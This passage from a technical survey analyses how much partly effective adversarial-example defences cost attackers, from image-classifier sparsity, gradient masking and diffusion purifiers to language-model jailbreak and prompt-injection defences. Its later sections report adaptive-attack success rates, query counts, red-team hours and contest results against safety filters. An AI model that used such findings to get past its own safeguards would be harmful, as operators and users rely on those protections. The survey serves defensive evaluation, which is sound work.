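If it excludes them, smoothing removes about 16% of the images that the undefended network classified correctly, and JPEG compression removes about 12%. These images probably already lay close to the decision boundary and had low sparsity, so excluding them raises the average even if the defence helps on none of the others. In the extreme case, where all the excluded images had a sparsity of zero, the average over the rest would be about 67.5 for smoothing (56.8/0.84) and 64.8 for JPEG compression (56.8/0.88). The exclusion could therefore account for up to about 11 of the 20.9 gained with smoothing and 8 of the 24.1 gained with JPEG compression, which leaves a gain in both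 cases.

If the program instead includes misclassified images, they count as nearly zero and lower the average, which could explain why L2 sparsity fell. If the defences changed only the share of misclassified images, the expected L2 sparsity would fall from the published baseline of 0.180 to 0.158 for JPEG compression and 0.151 for smoothing, close to the measured 0.161 and 0.147. The match may be a coincidence, given the sampling error, and it's poorer for the combined defence (0.152 expected, 0.174 measured). But if the program does include misclassified images, the L∞ gains are understated. Among correctly classified images, the L∞ average would be about 65 without a defence and 105 with either JPEG compression or smoothing.

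The comparison with adversarial training has a different problem, because that defence makes many images fully robust and the residual average excludes them. Olivier and Raj found that an image's sparsity on the undefended network helps to predict whether an adversarially trained network classifies it correctly, with a precision of 67% at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. If "correctly" means correctly under attack, the excluded images tend to be those that were already hard to attack without the defence. The average for adversarial training then covers images that are harder to defend, and its gain on a fixed set of images would be larger than the published one.

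The same thing may explain why, on ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had slightly lower sparsity than a similarly trained ResNet-18 (0.415 against 0.426), even though its robust accuracy was much higher (53.4% against 39.5%).

Comparing the networks on a fixed set of images would settle all of this, provided both networks classify each image correctly and an attack can fool both on it.

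### Could masked gradients imitate a partial effect?

A weak attack inflates measured sparsity, so a defence that only hinders PGD could look partly effective. Olivier and Raj expected that a masking defence would not raise sparsity, but this holds only if their attack overcomes the masking.

They took precautions when computing gradients. For JPEG compression, they used an existing differentiable version that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. If this approximation also replaced the real compression when the network classified the images, the measured sparsity applies to the approximation and not to real JPEG files. For feature squeezing and smoothing, they used the straight-through estimator, which ignores the defence when computing the gradient.

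This is a questionable choice for smoothing. A median filter usually outputs one of the values in the neighbourhood, so its true gradient goes entirely to the pixel that supplied that value. The straight-through estimator instead assigns the gradient to the pixel in the same position as the output, which may not have affected the output. Such errors may do little harm when the attacker can change every pixel. But in the L∞ sparsity test, the attacker can change only a few pixels scattered over the image, and a gradient that points to a pixel the filter ignores wastes one of those changes.

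The 0% robust accuracy shows that these gradients are good enough to find some successful perturbation in the full budget. Measuring sparsity is harder because the attack must find one in the smallest region that contains any, and an attack that succeeds in the full budget can still fail to do this.

Dong and colleagues' results for JPEG compression show that such errors can be large, since the fourfold gain in distance under BIM disappeared under NATTACK, which uses no gradients. Olivier and Raj may have used different networks and a different approximation to JPEG, but the rise in sparsity to explain here is only 42%.

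Two results in the sparsity experiment count against masking. Feature squeezing is the most obvious candidate for masking of the three defences, because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet its sparsity hardly rose. L2 sparsity did not rise for any defence, although the attacks used the same gradient substitutes for both norms. If those substitutes generally weakened PGD, L2 sparsity should have risen too. These results are good reasons to think masking isn't the whole explanation, but they can't rule out a problem specific to scattered pixels.

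Olivier and Raj report none of the checks that could settle this. They ran PGD for 20 steps in each region and did not show that the results held with more steps or a different loss. They did not compare PGD with a gradient-free attack, or plant a perturbation in a region to see whether PGD would find it.

A gradient-free comparison would take fairly little computation for L∞. The evaluator could take regions where PGD succeeded on the undefended network but failed on the defended one. With 57 free pixels, such a region has 171 free colour values, each set to either +ε or −ε. A simple search would flip one value at a time and keep each flip that brings the defended network closer to a wrong answer, using 171 queries per pass. If this search often succeeded where PGD had failed, the measured gain would be at least partly an artefact. The evaluator could also repeat the smoothing test with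 the filter's true gradient.

### Why L∞ sparsity might rise when L2 sparsity does not

If a defence pushed a flat boundary outwards, sparsity would normally rise for both norms. An L∞ sparsity of 56.8 out of 1,024 pixels corresponds to a boundary at 5.5% of the budget, and 80.9 to one at 7.9%. The same proportional shift would raise L2 sparsity from 0.180 to about 0.26. The measured value for JPEG compression was 0.161, so it did something other than push the boundary evenly outwards.

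One possible explanation is the shape of the regions, though Olivier and Raj do not offer it. In the L∞ test, the attacker controls a random scatter of pixels, about one in 18 for the undefended network, and the rest carry random noise. A median filter is particularly good at removing isolated changes. JPEG compression rounds fine patterns most heavily, and changes to scattered pixels consist largely of fine patterns. In the L2 test, the attacker can add any pattern of change to the random starting direction, including a broad, smooth one that survives both defences.

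According to this explanation, the two defences remove many fine-grained perturbations but leave the broad ones. They would be partly effective in the strict sense, because they remove some perturbations. But the gain would matter little against an attacker who can change every pixel, since that attacker can choose a broad pattern. An evaluator could test the explanation by giving the attacker square blocks of neighbouring pixels instead of scattered ones. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should disappear.

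The L2 result also does not show that the defences are ineffective against L2 perturbations. A difference in L2 sparsity must exceed about 0.013 with 1,000 images per network, or about 0.040 with 100, to be distinguishable from sampling error. Even a defence that removed 99% of successful perturbations might raise L2 sparsity by less than 0.01, too little for the test to detect. The data rule out only a large effect, such as that of RICAP or adversarial training, so the claim that L2 robustness is due to masking is too strong.

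### What a rise of 24 means

Olivier and Raj prove that sparsity varies roughly as n − log₂ k when k successful perturbations are scattered at random. Under that assumption, a rise of 24 in sparsity would mean that the number of successful perturbations fell by a factor of about 2²⁴, or 17 million. But the factor depends almost entirely on the assumption. The next table gives the factor by which the number of successful L∞ perturbations would fall under three readings of the same results. The calculation is not from Olivier and Raj.

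| Defence | Rise in L∞ sparsity | Scattered, counting colour values | Scattered, counting pixels | Flat boundary, counting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 24.1 | 18 million | 6 × 10²¹ | 30 |
| Spatial smoothing | 20.9 | 2 million | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 18 |
| Feature squeezing | 3.3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 29.8 | 900 million | 8 × 10²⁶ | 77 |

The third and fourth columns differ because one more free pixel multiplies the number of corners in a region by eight, while one more free colour value only doubles it.

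The last column assumes that the boundary is flat and its weights are normally distributed. A random corner then succeeds if a standard normal variable exceeds z, where

z = (AS/1024) · √(2 · 3072/π) ≈ 0.043 · AS

and AS is the L∞ sparsity in pixels. For the undefended network, z is 2.45 and about 0.7% of corners succeed. With JPEG compression, z is 3.49 and about 0.024% succeed, so the number falls by a factor of 30. An attacker who uses gradients would need only a 42% larger perturbation.

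Neither model describes these defences well. A flat boundary that moved outwards would have raised L2 sparsity, and independent scattering is unrealistic for any real network. The average rise of 24 pixels could also come from a quarter of the images gaining 96 pixels and the others gaining nothing. The measurements are reasonable evidence that something rose, but they aren't enough to work out how many perturbations the defence removed.

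### Later use

You and Lee used sparsity to test a new loss for adversarial training. Fast methods that use a one-step attack often miss the worst perturbations, so You and Lee train on a quantity that can never be smaller than the loss on the perturbed image. If z is the list of scores for the unaltered image, z′ the list for the perturbed one, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to z, their loss is

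L(z, y) + (z′ − z) · g + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Lowering it improves the answer on the unaltered image and tends to reduce how much the scores change under attack. The factor of ¼ comes from a proof that the cross-entropy loss, as a function of the scores, never curves by more than ½ in any direction.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and measured sparsity at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They report that the new loss increased sparsity for all the methods at every budget, which they take to mean fewer successful perturbations. They only plot the values, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with Olivier and Raj's figures.

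AutoAttack supports the direction of the result for most methods. The figures are for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, with the new loss used throughout training:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, usual loss | AutoAttack accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with varying step sizes (FGSM-CKPT) | 37.22% | 41.53% |
| FGSM with strong noise (N-FGSM) | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |
| FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) | 43.34% | 38.48% |

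FGSM-RS is the exception because its robust accuracy fell by nearly five points. Its sparsity still rose, if "all the methods" includes it. When robust accuracy falls, residual sparsity can rise without any real gain, because newly vulnerable images with high sparsity enter the average. For the other methods, higher robust accuracy removes such images from the average, so a rise in residual sparsity would be more convincing. You and Lee do not specify whether they average over vulnerable images only or also include robust images at the maximum value.

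Masking is a less likely explanation here than for JPEG compression. You and Lee also measured the curvature of the loss around 1,000 test images and found it was generally lower with the new loss. A smoother loss should make PGD's search easier, which would lower the measured sparsity. You and Lee describe L∞ sparsity as the average distance to the nearest successful perturbation, although the two are proportional only if the boundary is flat.

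These networks all had substantial robust accuracy, so the results don't test the verdict on JPEG compression and smoothing. Guo and colleagues' hypervolume figures for the same three preprocessing defences are too inconsistent to settle the question. A brief search found no replication of Olivier and Raj's results for broken defences, and no critique that examined whether masked gradients had inflated them. Their code is public, so an easy first step would be to remeasure the defended networks on the same 1,000 images as the baseline.

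## What does a partly effective defence cost an attacker, alone or combined with others?

A defence that leaves successful perturbations around every image can still make them harder to find. Evaluators can measure the extra work in attempts on the target, queries to the model, computing time, hours of human labour or money. Which measure matters depends on what the attacker is short of. A login system that locks an account after ten failures makes attempts scarce. An attacker with a copy of the model can try as often as their computing time allows.

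Masked gradients can also make an attack harder by all of these measures, so added difficulty doesn't prove that a defence removed any adversarial perturbations. It may still help the defender.

### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

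1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Tries | Chance of success if p = 5% | Chance of success if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 92% |

The attacker needs 1/p tries on average, which is 20 in the second column and 200 in the third, so a defence that cuts p to a tenth multiplies the attacker's work by ten. If a lockout stops the attacker after ten tries, the risk falls from 40% to 5%. If the attacker can make 500 tries, it falls only from near certainty to 92%.

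### When tries are not independent

The 5% might be an average over images. If the attack always works on 5% of them and never on the rest, the success rate after 50 tries is still 5%. If it has a 10% chance on half of the images and none on the other half, 50 tries succeed on just under 50% of all images, not the 92% that the formula gives. Whenever the chance differs between images, applying the formula to the average overstates the success rate after repeated tries.

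Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show this effect in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They attacked a k-winners-take-all network within an L2 budget of 0.5, but only in slices of the input space with one to six dimensions, which are small enough to search with a grid as well. Of the images on which any search method found a successful perturbation, PGD from one starting point succeeded on 63%. Ten starts succeeded on 86% and twenty on 91%, whereas ten would have reached 99.995% if starts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every image. On an undefended network, one start succeeded on 92% and ten on 100%.

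A PGD attacker therefore needs many more restarts against the network. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the network makes perturbations harder to find without making them rarer. The evidence supports the claim that they are harder to find, but these figures don't establish that they are no rarer, because each percentage covers only the network's own vulnerable images and doesn't show how many there were.

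An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because their chance of success rises from one try to the next.

### Randomised defences and persistent attackers

Many defences add fresh random noise to every input. An attacker can then keep submitting the same image until the noise happens to let the attack succeed. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the model's answer, without gradients or a search.

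If a randomised model labels an image correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability qᴺ. At q = 99%, only 37% of such images are labelled correctly all 100 times when submitted 100 times. A version with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker. The fixed version can do worse on a particular image if its one draw of noise is bad for that image. Averaged over many images, it is as accurate as the randomised version is on the first try, and resubmitting can only lower the randomised version's accuracy.

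Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into majority votes. The randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one as submissions accumulated, whatever the number of copies per vote, including the 100 that the method's designers had used. By their description, the test images had no crafted perturbation, so the test shows only the harm from repetition. If the noise is fixed, however, an attacker can know it in advance, and the proof behind the method's certificates no longer holds.

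They also tested whether randomness at least helps against a single PGD attack. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and randomised versions were equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. A defence built on an energy-based model gave nearly identical results either way. Randomness did help DiffPure, which had a robust accuracy of 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised the accuracy to 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise.

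### One purification or ten

DiffPure is a diffusion-based purifier that processes an image before it reaches the classifier. It adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images.

Researchers disagree about why this resists attack. Lucas and colleagues credit the denoising for most of the effect, since 67% of images survived without fresh noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attacks in which the attacker knows the random draws, and concluded instead that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes. Its maps suggest that purifiers rarely restore the original image,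 but often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction.

These results depend on attacks that may have been too weak. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report errors in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through a diffusion purifier. Some programs called the diffusion model at slightly wrong time steps because of rounding, and others left out part of the gradient. Earlier attacks also averaged over too few random draws. If the attack on DiffPure had any of these faults, the 88% and the 67% are too high.

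Kassis and colleagues also object to how evaluators had scored the attacks. Most had purified the final perturbed image once and checked the answer. With S test images and N purifications of each, the alternative is worst-case robustness:

1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the i-th purification of image j leads to a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. An image counts as robust only if all N purifications lead to the correct answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already argued that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from resubmission. Evaluators typically set N to 10, on the assumption that a system would then block the attacker. With corrected gradients and repeated purification, Kassis and colleagues found that robustness fell below 17.19%.

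Repetition alone could produce a drop of this size. If a perturbation fools the classifier after 16% of purifications, single-try accuracy is 84%, but only 17% of such images are classified correctly in all ten independent tries. But the published drop combines repetition with better gradients, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Ten tries may also be too few to represent a real attacker. Kassis and colleagues point out that a sender of spam or phishing messages can usually retry without limit.

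They suggest taking a majority vote over several purified copies. In the example above, with 11 copies per vote, the perturbation would fool the majority only 0.4% of the time, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten votes would be 4% instead of 83%. But voting helps the attacker once a perturbation fools more than half of the purifications. One that fools 60% of them would fool the majority in 75% of votes. Kassis and colleagues report that voting gave a partial but meaningful gain against norm-bounded attacks.

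They then defeated the vote with perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. These perturbations are limited by a measure of visual similarity rather than a standard L2 or L∞ budget, so their success doesn't cancel the gain at those budgets. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers drop to 0.0% under this attack and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. Given the history of such claims by a defence's own designers, the second result needs an independent test.

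### Counting queries to language models

For language models, the main measures of a defence's partial effect are the number of attempts and hours an attacker needs, because text has no agreed equivalent of an L2 or L∞ budget. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

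*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences designed to stop jailbreaks, prompt injections or both. Most of the designers had reported near-zero attack success rates, often using a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

For the defences against prompt injection, they also recorded how many queries an automated search needed for its first success. The search had up to 800 queries in each of 80 test scenarios. The table gives the results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Ordinary tasks" is the share of legitimate work the system still completed.

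| Defence | Ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

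Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which only rearrange or mark the text the model reads, added almost nothing to the attacker's work. PIGuard, a filter that screens the text first, made the search three and a half times longer and stopped it in 29% of scenarios. It also prevented the system from doing nearly half of its ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep their advantage if operators tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

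The median number of queries can mislead, because it leaves out the scenarios in which the search failed. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Sandwiching lowered the success rate from 75% to 69% and the median from 58 queries to 38. The defence may just have removed scenarios from the median by stopping searches that would have taken many queries. It probably did not make the search easier. Residual sparsity has the same flaw. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini in only 47% of scenarios. The reported median is 73.5 queries, but a median over all scenarios would exceed 800.

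A defence can make attacks take more queries even if it barely lowers their success rate. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The search attack still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the original model, but the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. Nasr and colleagues say that MetaSecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". That description is fairer for an attacker who can make 800 queries than for one who can make only 20.

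The queries within each search were far from independent. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so further queries in the same run added little. Nasr and colleagues expect that several separate runs would do better, because results varied a lot from run to run. By contrast, another of their attacks, which trains a language model to write the inputs, failed almost completely at first against a defence called Data Sentinel, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved them quickly. An evaluator who stopped early and put the initial failure rate into the formula would have greatly overestimated how many tries an attacker would need.

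### What people achieve

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the search with many people, often hundreds. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

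The contest also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defence. MELON, which runs the model a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions in the two runs, reduced the share from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If submissions were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed would be 99.7% without the defence and 18% with it.

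But in 17 of the 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended one. The defences probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations, and participants differed widely in skill. The share of successful submissions is therefore not the p in the formula, and the low figure for MELON may be misleading for the same reasons. The automated search succeeded against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89% of scenarios, with a median of 20 queries.

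### Hours and dollars

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), describes this in *State of Jailbreaks* as a recipe that bypasses safeguards consistently over the many exchanges a harmful project would require. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

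The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent figure of the same order. It reported in May that the red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

A single time like this gives only a very rough estimate of the average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, an observed time of six hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95% confidence. If the 40-fold increase compares one break of each model, its size is also very uncertain. The increase is probably real, though, because two equally resistant models would produce one that large only about once in 41 comparisons. The time also depends on the team's skill and the tools it has built up, so if the team improves between tests, the measured increase will understate the safeguards'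 effect.

The gain seems to come from the safeguards rather than from more capable models. Davies reports that capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

*AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) measures attackers' effort in money. One of its measures divides the total spent on attacking a model in a given subject area by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The paper acknowledges that this average has a weakness, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak and many of those found may be minor variations of each other. If evaluators spend $8,000 before their first success and then $2,000 on 99 variations of it, the average is $100 per jailbreak, even though the first one cost $8,000. The paper therefore also estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak.

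Errors in judging which attacks succeeded also distort the estimated cost. In a check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leaderboard's automatic grader missed 21 of the 85 outputs that human reviewers had labelled positive. If a count of jailbreaks missed a quarter of them, the estimated average cost per jailbreak would be a third too high.

### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

If two defences each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks will get past both only if the defences fail independently. Suppose that, of 1,000 perturbations that fool an undefended model, 100 get past defence A and 100 get past defence B. If these are the same 100 perturbations, 10% get past both.

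| How the two groups overlap | Perturbations that get past both | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Half in common | 50 | 5% |
| Identical | 100 | 10% |

The rule that holds in every row is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

If defences A and B each fail on 10% of perturbations, both fail on 1% only if B fails as often on the perturbations that beat A as on the rest. This is unlikely when the two defences rely on similar networks or remove the same fine patterns from an image.

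In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built perturbations against each of three detectors of adversarial CIFAR-10 images and measured how often those perturbations also fooled the other two. Each detector is named after its designer.

| Built to fool | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
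| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Adding Feinman's detector to Gong's would stop only 4% of the perturbations built to fool Gong's alone, while adding Gong's to Feinman's would stop 79% of those built to fool Feinman's alone. But an attacker who knows about both detectors can look for a perturbation that fools them together, so neither percentage predicts how much harder the combination makes the attack.

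Sharing an architecture also makes models vulnerable to the same perturbations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomised ensembles whose members shared an architecture and received ordinary training. PGD found single perturbations that fooled every member, without averaging over the randomness.

### How much extra distortion a combination requires

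He and colleagues attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of them. The first, feature squeezing with smoothing, rejected an image if the model's probabilities differed too much between the original, colour-reduced and smoothed versions. The second combined a general classifier with a group of specialists that each handled some of the classes. The third rejected an image if any of its three detectors flagged it as adversarial. The attacks succeeded on every image for the two combinations with reported success rates, and He and colleagues compared the average L2 size of the perturbations.

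| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing and smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, squeezing with smoothing required 23.3% more distortion than squeezing alone. The specialists required 81.2% more than a single classifier, and the three detectors about 60% more than an undefended network. He et al. describe the distortion required against the three detectors together as barely more than that required against the strongest one alone. They conclude that combining weak defences does not make a strong one, since the perturbations remained small.

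In the second row, the combination unexpectedly needed less distortion than one of its parts, probably because the attack on squeezing alone was poor. That attack ignored the rounding when it computed gradients and relied on chance to find images that still fooled the model after rounding. In the attack on the combination, the probabilities for the different versions of an image differed by 0.168 in total on average, so the probability of any one class typically differed by no more than 0.084. Most of those perturbations must therefore have fooled the model on the colour-reduced version too, unless it had chosen the wrong class by a narrow margin. This suggests that the true distance for squeezing alone is nearer to 0.6 than to 0.945, or lower still. Olivier and Raj's attack reduced accuracy to 0% within a distance of 0.5 on a similar defence, and their sparsity figures are only weak evidence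 that smoothing and squeezing complement each other.

The 81.2% may also be too high because the attack on the specialists had to produce a particular wrong answer chosen at random, while the baseline attack could apparently produce any wrong answer. When the required answer was instead one the model often confuses with the correct answer, the average distortion was 1.86.

These results don't rule out a benefit from combining defences. A 60% increase in distance, if it is real, would make a defence partly effective under the definition used here, even though a distance of 0.18 is well within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But He and colleagues used one attack on at most 100 images per dataset, and a better attack would probably reduce the gains.

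*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many more defences, because two or three image transformations are unlikely to be effective against every kind of attack. It trains a separate classifier for each of many transformations and combines their answers, on the grounds that weak defences complement each other as their number and diversity grow. In terms of the small example, diversity should reduce the overlap. But if an attacker can compute gradients through the whole ensemble, even an overlap of ten perturbations out of 1,000 is enough, provided PGD leads to one of them.

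### A combination that looked strong

The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence looked strong until Zhang and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%. They note that most of its components extend earlier ideas that had failed individually. The attack took skill and care, but they report that existing techniques were enough to break the defence.

The attack used up to 400 steps and up to 100 random draws per step, or as many as 40,000 gradients per image. That is about a thousand times the few dozen usually needed to attack an undefended network successfully. However, Olivier and Raj computed 20,000 gradients for a smaller network in a few seconds on one graphics card, so even allowing for a much larger network, the attack probably takes minutes per image.

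The remaining 11% is a gain over an undefended network, whose robust accuracy at this budget is about 0%, but a persistent attacker could reduce that 11% further. Zhang and colleagues repeated each test ten times because the defence is random. Under their PGD attack, the network still classified an average of 11.3 of the 100 images correctly, with a standard deviation of 2.5 between runs.

That spread gives a rough estimate of what a second try would do. If qᵢ is the chance that image i survives one run, the average number of survivors is Σqᵢ and the variance is Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The expected number that survive two independent runs is

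Σqᵢ² = Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = 11.3 − 2.5² ≈ 5

About 5% of images would therefore survive two tries, less than half as many as would survive one. This estimate is rough, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is only accurate to within about a quarter. It also assumes that images survive independently of each other. The calculation is not from Zhang and colleagues' paper.

### Does a higher cost deter attackers?

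One argument for partial defences is that many real attackers are neither expert nor patient. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If a jailbreak takes an expert several hours, someone who tries a few prompts on impulse will probably give up. An attacker who has to send hundreds of queries to a monitored service also risks losing their account before succeeding.

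The opposing argument is that attackers need to find a jailbreak only once. A universal jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find works out to six minutes per person if 1,000 people share it. Nasr and colleagues set a much higher standard and do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. They contrast such a defence with encryption, which would take more computation to break than any existing technology can deliver.

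Both arguments can be right, because an attack takes two kinds of effort. If discovering a method takes effort H and applying it to one target takes effort c, then n attacks take H + nc. Sharing the method spreads H over everyone who uses it, but each target still takes c. For a universal jailbreak, c is close to zero. For image perturbations, the attacker usually has to repeat the search for each image, so a defence that forces the search to use 40,000 gradients still does so after someone publishes the code. A defence that mainly raises H therefore protects only until the method spreads, while one that raises c keeps protecting after that, but only if c is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. A few minutes of computing is rarely enough.

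An attack method that spreads also becomes easier for the defender to notice and block. The UK government says that AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. A company that runs its model as a service can change its safeguards for every user at once, but a developer who has released a model's weights can't, because attackers can keep using the copies they already downloaded.
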